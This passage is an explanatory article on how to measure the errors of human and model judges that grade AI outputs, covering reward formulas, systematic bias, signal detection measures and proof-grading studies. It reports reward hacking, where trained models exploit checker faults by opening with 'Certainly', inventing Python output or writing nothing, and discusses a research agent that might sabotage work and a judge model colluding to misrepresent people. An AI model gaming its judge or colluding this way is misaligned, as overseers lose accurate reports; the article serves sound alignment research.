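# Testing simulated human judges: comparison with known answers, and checks for bias where no answer key exists

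## Why consistent mistakes by human judges matter in AI training

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by grading its outputs. The model answers a question, a judge rates the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. In arithmetic, the judge can be a program that compares the answer with an answer key. For most of what people want from AI, such as sound advice or a research plan that would work, no key exists. The rating must then come from a person, or from a second model that predicts the rating a person would give.

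In AI training, a human judge is a person whose verdict on an output is used to reward or correct the AI. A simulated judge is a model that gives the verdict in that person's place. The ground truth is the correct verdict, which someone has to establish independently of the judge.

Human and simulated judges both make mistakes, and the effect on training depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Random errors on one answer in ten mostly slow the model's progress. A judge who consistently accepts wrong answers when they sound confident does more damage, because the model is rewarded for sounding confident and learns to do it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that AI oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" and that the errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system.

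### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning, the usual method, repeats a loop in which the model writes several answers to one question and the judge marks each one. In the simplest case the mark is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and it serves as the reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less so. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this to natural selection, since kinds of answer that score above average become more common and the rest die out. The loop never uses the ground truth, so if the judge accepts a wrong answer, the algorithm treats it exactly like a right one.

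Training an AI takes far more verdicts than people can supply, because people are slower and more expensive than computers. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human verdicts, train a model to predict them, and use that model as the judge from then on. This simulated judge learns from people's decisions, including their mistakes. Neural networks can learn fairly well from labels with random errors, but they do badly when the errors all lean the same way, because they learn the consistent error as a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents this argument for biases that arise from the state raters are in while they work. If tired raters favour a certain kind of phrasing, for example, the model that imitates them will reward that phrasing, and the AI in training will then produce more of it.

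### Debate, and the judge at the end of it

Grading answers directly stops working once the judge can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems defend competing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a debate about where someone should go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no reply. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, but does need to be able to follow the argument. The hope is that a system that lies will lose, because an equally able opponent can expose the lie.

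In more elaborate versions of debate, the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to a single sub-question, and the judge rules only on the last and smallest one. This makes the judge's task easier, but it also makes the answers to all the larger questions depend on that one ruling.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It gives a strong judge reasoning they could not have produced alone, but if a judge likes hearing a prejudice confirmed, the best debater is the one who confirms it. Their intuition is that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. In one of their informal trials, a lay judge watched two experts argue a question in theoretical computer science and picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding, so did not correct it.

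### Random error and systematic error

Random error varies from one judgement to the next and averages out over many, while systematic error recurs on the same kind of item. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition that suits training. An error is random if the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. If the chance also depends on the question or on what else the answer contains, the error is systematic, and a model can learn to trigger it or to avoid it.

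A short derivation shows why random error is fairly harmless. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers at rate *t* and wrong answers at rate *f*, the false acceptance rate. Suppose also that a share *a* of the model's answers is correct. A correct answer comes up with probability *a* and earns on average *t*; a wrong one comes up with probability 1 − *a* and earns on average *f*. Hence:

expected reward = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *a*

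The first term, *f*, is the same for every way of answering, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. This leaves accuracy multiplied by *t* − *f*. As long as *t* exceeds *f*, a more accurate way of answering gets a higher reward, and training makes it more likely.

A bad judge makes the multiplier, *t* − *f*, smaller. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, ten extra percentage points of accuracy raise the expected reward by 0.08. With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, they raise it by 0.02. Telling that smaller difference from chance takes roughly sixteen times as many judgements, but training still pushes the model towards accuracy.

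Rad and colleagues worked out that, under a standard training algorithm, accuracy should rise when *t* is above *f*, drift when the two are equal, and fall when *t* is below *f*. They then trained a model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy switched from rising to falling at the point they had predicted.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects a good number of exceptions to this rule. In one study, a Qwen model improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards on 40% of the questions were backwards, compared with 76% when it was trained on clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were backwards, although the formula predicts slow progress at worst. False acceptances also do somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same value of *t* − *f*. And with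 a fixed training budget, slower learning can mean a worse model at the end. The assumption that random error averages out is a decent first approximation, but it is safer for some models than for others.

### When the error depends on style

The derivation quietly assumed that *f* is the same for every kind of answer. Drop that assumption and the guarantee goes with it.

Take a model that can answer in two styles, with invented but unremarkable numbers. The judge accepts correct answers at rate 0.9 in either style. In the plain style the model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers. In the persuasive style the model is right only 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 70% of the wrong answers:

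plain style: 0.1 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.58

persuasive style: 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.7) × 0.4 = 0.78

Training will favour the persuasive style, which is wrong more often. This happens even though *t* exceeds *f* in both styles, so the judge passes the earlier test in each. The plain style would have to be right 85% of the time to catch up. The persuasive style would score higher than the plain style even if it were never right, because its wrong answers score 0.70.

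An average error rate measured before training would be a poor guide to the error rate after training. Suppose the model first uses the persuasive style for one answer in twenty. The judge's overall false acceptance rate is then about 14%, which looks tolerable. If training moves the model entirely to the persuasive style, and each style stays as accurate as it was, the rate rises to 70%. The average reward rises from 0.59 to 0.78, which would look like successful training, but accuracy falls from 59% to 40%.

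Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained small models on sums with a checker that was correct except for planted faults. One fault made the checker accept any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with "Certainly" and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, against 86% with a clean checker, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The formula explains the stall, because once every answer contains the word, right and wrong answers both earn 1, so *t* − *f* is zero and training no longer favours correct answers.

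A fault that rewarded the word "python" did far more damage. The model began writing Python-like code and inventing the output, and its accuracy fell below 1%. Faults that made the checker reject correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model worked around them. The checker's initial error rate did not predict any of these outcomes, and Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse even when that rate was very low.

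More data does not correct consistent mistakes by human judges. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves, for one basic reinforcement learning method, that averaging over more trials shrinks the random error in a training signal but leaves systematic bias in the reward unchanged.

All of this evidence comes from programs and model judges, for which experimenters can plant a fault or look up the truth. There is less evidence about people. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related questions with reference answers, and committees of three unassisted people got 62.5% of the questions right. Their errors also tended to fall on the same questions as those of AI models, with a correlation of about 0.41. This makes it difficult to treat human error as purely random, since random errors would have put the correlation near zero. But it doesn't prove that people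 share a bias a model could exploit, because part of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for everybody.

### Two limits on error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about judges before relying on them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The plan is to train the agent through debate until it is honest nearly all the time.

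To argue that debate leads to honesty, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a judge to rule on each. Such a debate would be impractical to run, so real debate is a shortcut meant to reach the same result. But even a perfect shortcut only reproduces the exhaustive debate's conclusion, which is no more reliable than the judge's rulings. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because they expect them to average out during training, but they ask for limits on two systematic errors: the human judge's error relative to reality, and the simulated judge's error relative to the human.

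Guaranteeing that a simulated judge is accurate requires limits on both the human's errors and the simulation's disagreements with the human. A perfect simulation of a biased person reproduces the bias, and a poor simulation can make mistakes that an excellent human judge would not. With both limits in place, the simulation's error rate is at most their sum. For example, if the human is wrong on at most 5 of 100 questions and the simulation disagrees with the human on at most 3, the simulation is wrong on at most 8, because it can be wrong only where the human is wrong or where the two disagree.

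To study the human limit, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates. In domains such as mathematics, where someone can establish the right answer independently of the judge, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with that answer. In other domains, they could at least check whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable, or whether judges fall for biases that psychologists already know about.

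They suggest a different kind of evidence for the simulation, where their main worry is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. They propose testing whether the model is capable of the reasoning and deception this would take, and argue that a model without these abilities can't be misrepresenting people on purpose. They leave open whether this argument would hold for a very capable judge model. A test for deception would also miss a model that predicts people badly but is far too weak to scheme.

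The doubts they list about the human limit are more basic, and there are three.

Results from mathematics may not carry over to this safety case, because rates *t* and *f* measured on proofs describe how people judge proofs, and the judge here would rule on questions about AI research. Some of those questions have no checkable answer, and people have the worst record on questions of that kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that whole scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas.

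Researchers can only test for biases they have thought of, but training reinforces any output that raises the reward, including output that exploits a bias nobody knew about. Gupta and Joshi report that a model judge sometimes accepted empty answers, a weakness nobody had planted. In five of ten training runs on mathematics problems, the model being trained collapsed, mostly into writing nothing.

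Nobody knows how low the error needs to be. That depends on how many wrong outputs are tolerable where the system is deployed, a number the safety case does not specify.

Buhl and colleagues propose these checks but do not carry them out. Many details of their sketch are hypothetical, and they say the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to get. They have some hope that it would help to use better tools, choose judges better, or let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

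### Where the proposal came from

Geoffrey Irving and Askell proposed the core of this idea six years before the sketch, which Irving also co-wrote. They had noticed a problem with testing debate. If developers have a source of truth, they can train on it directly and have little need for debate, but without one, nobody can tell whether debate found the right answer. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't, with people playing the debaters until machines were good enough. They also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another, noting that expertise often doesn't but the ability to weigh an argument might.

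A test can expose a biased judge even when the right answers are only partly known. In a well-known field experiment, economists answered real job advertisements with otherwise identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names, and the name changed the chance of a reply. No one knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name, so the difference in replies is enough to show bias.

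The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body where most of the sketch's authors work, turned this into a research programme in May 2025. UK AISI writes safety case sketches to find gaps in them, then looks for specialists who can fill those gaps. One gap is human input, which UK AISI gave to cognitive scientists. The agenda's page on the topic, *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell for its list of open problems, which include whether to give more weight to confident raters and whether raters do better after discussing a case. It also states an assumption that the whole programme depends on, which is that an output has some true quality that could in theory be known, even if no one can see it yet. Without this assumption, there would be no basis for calling an unusual judgement wrong.

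Progress since then has been modest. In the 2026 preprint *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving and Buhl, write that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". The first of the five bottlenecks they name is biased and context-sensitive judgement, and another is the difficulty of checking work that takes more expertise than the judge has. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and an overlapping group of colleagues, is more specific about the first. Psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, and that a number mentioned in passing pulls their estimates towards it. Researchers have rarely applied that work to people judging open-ended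 text, which is what the people who grade AI systems spend much of their time doing.

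## How a judge's error is measured when the right answer is known

Calibrating a judge means comparing the judge's verdicts with ground truth to estimate the errors and, where possible, correct for them. This is easiest in a verifiable domain such as mathematics, where a patient expert or a proof-checking program can usually check whether a proof is valid without relying on the judge.

Researchers choose a set of proofs, establish the correct verdict on each, and collect verdicts from judges who don't know the answers. They then count the four possible outcomes and work out how far chance could have shifted the counts.

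### Setting up the test

The test set has to contain many flawed proofs, because only these can show whether a judge accepts proofs that are wrong. The proofs should also resemble those the judge will see later. A judge who catches students' mistakes may still miss the flaws in a proof by an AI that has learned to make its proofs convincing.

Researchers have to establish the ground truth without the judge's help, for example by planting errors in valid proofs or by having a program check every step. Mistakes in the answer key distort the result, and they are hard to rule out outside mathematics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments by AI systems about little-known technologies. They caution that they wrote the true and false statements themselves and that no domain expert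 checked them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) treats the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so a model that repeats a mistake most of them made is scored as right.

Judges shouldn't see the answer key, and whoever writes the key shouldn't see the judges' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend items missing from a catalogue, reports that the form used by the human labellers displayed the model judge's verdict. Displaying the verdict pulls labels towards it and makes the judge look more accurate.

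Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence rating, such as "accept, 80% sure". Carro and colleagues collected both before and after people read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Each person judged only one debate, so no earlier debate could affect their answers.

### Reading the table

Suppose that a judge has examined 1,000 proofs, of which 600 are correct and 400 are flawed:

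| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Flawed proofs | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Four summary figures follow:

false rejection rate = 60 / 600 = 10%

false acceptance rate = 100 / 400 = 25%

accuracy = (540 + 300) / 1,000 = 84%

flawed share of accepted proofs = 100 / 640 = 15.6%

The 25% and the 15.6% describe the same hundred flawed proofs that the judge accepted, first as a share of all flawed proofs and then as a share of all accepted proofs. A developer can use the 25% to see how often the judge misses flawed work and the 15.6% to decide how far to trust an accepted proof. The 15.6% depends heavily on how many of the proofs were flawed. If only 100 of the 1,000 proofs were correct, a judge with the same two error rates would accept 90 correct proofs and 225 flawed ones, so 71% of the accepted proofs would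 be flawed.

Comparing only the totals is also a mistake, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can largely cancel out. The judge gets 160 verdicts wrong, but it accepts 640 proofs when 600 deserve it, so the totals differ by only four percentage points. In the audit of recommenders, the model judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so its net error was only 4%.

The false acceptance rate averages over different kinds of flaw. Suppose 80 of the 400 flawed proofs leave out a case that the argument needed to cover, and the judge accepts 60 of these but only 40 of the other 320. The rate is then 75% for missing cases and 12.5% for other flaws. The overall rate of 25% doesn't show this weakness, which a model could exploit just as it exploited the persuasive style in the previous section. Differences of this size do occur. The same recommender judge was wrong on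 about 2% of items from one catalogue and 22% from another.

### Sensitivity and leniency

A judge might accept a quarter of flawed proofs because they look just like correct ones, or because the judge tends to accept proofs when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how sound each proof is, which can be pictured as a score. Correct proofs score higher on average, but scores vary, so the scores of correct and incorrect proofs form two overlapping bell curves. The judge accepts any proof that scores above some threshold. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the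 peaks to the threshold. A negative *c* means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the judge is lenient.

We can't observe the scores, but we can calculate both quantities from the two acceptance rates. Let *t* be the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, here 0.90, and *f* the false acceptance rate, here 0.25. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.90) = 1.282 and *z*(0.25) = −0.674.

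d′ = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*) = 1.282 + 0.674 ≈ 1.96

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*f*)] = −½ × (1.282 − 0.674) ≈ −0.30

This judge can tell correct proofs from flawed ones fairly well but leans towards accepting. If it leaned equally far towards rejecting, with *c* = +0.30 and d′ unchanged, its two error rates would swap, and it would accept 75% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. On these 1,000 proofs, accuracy would drop from 84% to 81%, but the number of flawed proofs accepted would fall from 100 to 40. The stricter version would therefore be better for a developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad work, despite its lower accuracy.

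The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so a remedy aimed at their eyesight or attention would fail.

Changing what a judge expects can move the criterion too. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), language models had to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and the prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. In 14 comparisons, the answers varied enough for a clean test of both the criterion and d′. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, but d′ did so in only three.

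A judge's leniency in a test where 40% of the proofs are flawed may therefore be a poor guide to leniency where 1% are. Sensitivity could also drop when flaws are rare. UK AISI warns that people checking work that is almost all acceptable struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect. Researchers can test it with confidence ratings, but not with accept-or-reject verdicts alone. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used such ratings to test three language models over 168,000 trials and found unequal widths in all three. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion, so it no longer measures ability alone. Researchers should publish the raw counts alongside d′.

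### What confidence ratings add

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a judge claims to be and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

The Brier score is a common measure of a judge's error. For each verdict, researchers take the judge's stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A verdict given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A judge who always states 50% scores 0.25.

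The judge in the table is right 84% of the time. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 84%, it would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.134, but its ratings would not show which verdicts to distrust. Suppose a second judge, equally accurate, is 95% sure of 700 verdicts and gets 665 of them right, and is 58% sure of the other 300 and gets 175 right. This judge is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.106, because the Brier score measures both calibration and how well the ratings separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones.

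Real debate judges have had unimpressive scores. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after they read a debate. Scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 among those who heard from a single AI adviser, which is considerably worse than answering "50%" every time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. But in every setting, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be 90% to 100% sure, and a developer would be most tempted to trust those verdicts.

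A separate measure, meta-d′, covers only how well a judge can tell its own right verdicts from its wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal judge, whose confidence draws on all the evidence behind each verdict, would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the real judge's. If the judge in the table had a meta-d′ of 1.37, dividing it by the judge's d′ of 1.96 would give 0.7, meaning that the judge lost 30% of the evidence behind its verdicts when rating its confidence in them.

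A judge can have higher sensitivity, meaning it is better at telling true from false, without being better at knowing when it is right. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* applied signal detection theory to people judging news. Democrats were better at spotting false stories but had no better sense of when they were right.

Meta-d′ needs a lot of data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures, including meta-d′, and found none without faults. Many depended strongly on how hard the task was. To test their precision, Rahnev made the confidence ratings slightly misleading on 2% of trials. With 400 trials per person, the average measure fell by about one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation, which is just about noticeable. With 50 trials, the drop was a third of that. Most measures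 also gave people rather different scores on different occasions, so judges that a developer picks by meta-d′ may not be the ones who do well next time.

### Scoring a debate claim by claim

One proposal would apply these measures to individual claims within a debate. The judge would rate the truth of each claim, give a confidence rating, and then pick the winner. Researchers would calculate d′ and meta-d′ across the claims and see which ones had misled the judge. The proposal describes earlier debate research as limited to binary verdicts, which isn't quite right. Besides the studies above, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had already calculated Brier scores for 21 human judges. Measuring individual claims would still add to this earlier work.

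The proposal's conversions from d′ to accuracy need correcting. It equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%. When a judge with a neutral criterion rates claims one at a time, the share correct is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts standard deviations back into a share. This gives 69% for a d′ of 1 and 84% for a d′ of 2. When the judge instead picks the true claim from a true and a false one shown side by side, Stanislaw and Todorov's formula is Φ(d′/√2), which gives 76% and 92%. The proposal's 75% probably comes from the side-by-side task, and its 84% fits claims rated one at a time. A judge would need a d′ of about 1.35 to get 75% of claims right when rating them one at a time.

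The proposal also wrongly treats the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ as a measure of calibration. A judge who adds ten points to every confidence rating becomes overconfident, but the ratio stays the same because the ratings still rank the verdicts in the same order.

Even after these repairs, somebody would have to establish the truth of every claim, not just of the final answer. The proposal also alternates between telling true claims from false ones and telling honest claims from manipulative ones, which are different tasks because a true claim can be manipulative. Claims in the same debate depend on each other, so a judge who misunderstands the question may get ten of them wrong for that one reason.

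### Telling random from systematic error

A table with one verdict per proof can't show whether the judge's errors are random. Several verdicts on the same proof can. Suppose that five judges examine every proof and that each has the error rates in the table. If each has an independent 25% chance of accepting any flawed proof, the chance that at least three of the five accept it is:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10

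If the five judges err independently, a majority vote would accept about 41 of the 400 flawed proofs, where a single judge accepts 100. If all five instead accept the same 100 proofs and reject the other 300, each judge's table is unchanged, but the majority still accepts 25%. Adding more judges who make the same errors would not lower that rate.

The pattern of votes shows whether the judges' errors are independent or fully shared. If the errors were independent, all five judges would reject about 95 of the 400 flawed proofs, and all five would accept a flawed proof less than once in 400. If the errors were fully shared, the judges would unanimously reject 300 and unanimously accept 100.

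Real judges probably fall somewhere in between, as in the example of the missing cases. If each judge independently accepts 75% of proofs with a missing case and 12.5% of other flawed proofs, a majority accepts 90% of proofs with a missing case and under 2% of the others. The overall acceptance rate for flawed proofs falls to 19% because voting removes nearly all the scattered errors. But voting also makes the panel more likely to accept a proof with a missing case, because most judges accept those proofs.

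Comparing judges with each other won't reveal a quirk that only one of them has, since across a panel such quirks look like random error. Researchers can find these quirks by giving a judge the same proofs again some weeks later. Finding them matters when a simulated judge learns from a single person.

Kohli measured how much judges overlap, using nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Let *k* be the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two:

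effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated. Kohli found a correlation (φ) of 0.39 between the models' errors, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Items that were hard for everybody explained less than a seventh of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, at least when difficulty was measured by how much people disagreed. A similar but rougher estimate put human panels at between four and six independent votes, so people shared fewer errors than the models did, but still many.

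### Weighting verdicts by confidence

UK AISI lists two ways to use raters' confidence in training. Developers could give less weight to verdicts a rater is unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

The gain from weighting votes by confidence can be large under favourable conditions. If judges err independently, state their confidence accurately, and start with no reason to favour either verdict, the best weight for a vote is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the vote is right. A judge who is 90% sure gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is 60% sure gets 0.41, so one judge who is 90% sure outvotes five who are 60% sure.

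Results with people are more modest. Carro and colleagues found that after a debate, a plain majority of human judges was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted majority 65.3%. The debate raised both figures by about 19 points, so the weighted majority's lead stayed the same. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

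Weighting can reduce the influence of guesses and badly calibrated individuals, but it cannot fix a mistake that most judges make confidently, and may well make that mistake count for more. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to set each model's weight, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. In training, if confident verdicts produce larger rewards, a model can also increase its reward by making its judges feel sure, whether or not it is right.

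### How many items are enough

The table's false acceptance rate of 25% is based on 400 flawed proofs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 29%. If the judge had accepted 10 of 40 flawed proofs, the rate would still be 25%, but the range would be about 14% to 40%. The 600 correct proofs don't narrow either range, because the rate is calculated only from flawed proofs.

A judge that makes no errors in a test may still make them in training. Suppose a judge rejects all of 300 flawed proofs. If its actual false acceptance rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. So the test cannot rule out a rate of 1%, at which the judge would wrongly accept 1,000 of 100,000 flawed outputs in training. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would require the judge to reject about 3,000 flawed proofs without error. A perfect record also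 leaves d′ without a finite value. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy is to replace the zero rate with 0.5 divided by the number of items, so that 0 out of 300 becomes about 0.17%.

These figures assume that the items are independent, which 300 variations on ten proofs would not be. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. To allow for the similarity between comments on the same paper, the study estimated uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing whole papers at random rather than single comments.

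### Correcting a judge's acceptance rate

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate how many outputs in a new batch are correct without checking each one. The judge's acceptance rate is *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *a*, where *a* is the share of outputs that are correct. This is the formula for expected reward from the previous section, and solving it for *a* gives:

*a* = (acceptance rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

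If the judge in the table accepts half of a new batch of 1,000 proofs, the estimated share of correct proofs is (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 38%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges, along with a range that reflects uncertainty in both the new batch and the error rates, here about 32% to 45%. They also suggest checking around ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, then using the remaining checks on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

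The correction works badly with weak judges or small samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close. With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, dividing by 0.2 makes any chance error in the acceptance rate five times as large. For one catalogue, the audit of recommenders had only three labelled examples of one kind, and the correction produced negative percentages. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 checked items per condition, the corrected difference between two conditions could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

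Larger samples don't remove the assumption that *t* and *f* are the same in the new batch as in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs had comments from two human reviewers, a combination missing from the 164, and the researchers call the transfer "plausible but untested".

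The assumption is especially doubtful in AI training, because the model keeps changing how it answers. In the persuasive-style example, the judge ended up accepting 78% of the trained model's answers. With the false acceptance rate from before training, about 14%, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at 84%. Its true accuracy was 40%, and recalibrating the judge on the trained model's own answers would have given the correct figure.

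## What happens when people judge mathematical proofs

Every calculation in the previous section used proofs whose correct verdict was already known. In mathematics, that knowledge can come from an answer key, a known flaw in the proof, experts who grade to a common marking scheme, or a formal proof checked by a program such as Lean. All four are called ground truth, but each establishes something different, so a judge who looks wrong by one standard can be right by another.

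### Answer keys and known flaws

An answer key covers only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took competition problems with a definite answer, kept only the AI solutions that reached it, and asked people to judge the reasoning. When a sound proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. If a careful judge rejected those o3 solutions, a researcher scoring the judge against the answer key would wrongly record each rejection as an error.

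A known flaw in a proof shows that the proof fails and where. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. These are natural mistakes by people who believed their proofs, so they are probably a better test than artificial ones. But nobody has confirmed that the rest of each paper is correct. If a judge objects to another step, the objection may be a false alarm or a second genuine flaw, so Barkallah and colleagues can give only an upper limit on false alarms. The collection also leaves out errors that every reader missed, which are the ones a model could exploit for longest.

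*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of worked solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts noted where the flawed solutions go wrong. Models made some of the mistakes unprompted. The researchers told models to introduce others, and people then reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. The mathematics set has 190 solutions.

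If we know where the flaw is, we can test judges more strictly. A judge may reject a flawed solution because of a step that is sound, and scoring only the verdict would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues score the diagnosis separately from the verdict, so in mathematics the judge also has to find the first error.

So far the researchers have mostly tested AI models this way. Their "expert baseline" for mathematics shows how often o3, after seeing the labelled correct and flawed solutions, agreed with the solutions' writers about where the first error was, so it isn't a human judge's score. The set could be used to measure how often people miss mathematical flaws, but these figures don't measure that. The flaws are also serious enough to produce a wrong final answer, so a judge tested on them never sees a right answer with a flawed proof.

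### Experts with a marking scheme

Most new proofs have neither an answer key nor a known flaw, so a qualified person has to read them. A passing verdict means that this reader, following a stated rule, accepts the proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Over four weeks, the judges graded 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six AI models had written the proofs for 1,010 competition problems, and the judges marked about 43% as correct. Written guidelines explained which omissions a correct proof may contain. Judges could abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs, and the two verdicts matched in 90.4% of cases.

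Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) did something similar for research mathematics in *IMProofBench*, using 77 problems set by working mathematicians. The person who set a problem also grades the AI solutions to it, without knowing which model wrote them, and awards 0 to 3 points for no, minor, major or full progress. To check the grading, Schmitt and colleagues compared 144 pairs of grades that different people had given to the same solution. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, leaving 15 pairs that differed by two or three points.

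Some of this agreement would occur even if the graders handed out grades at random. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

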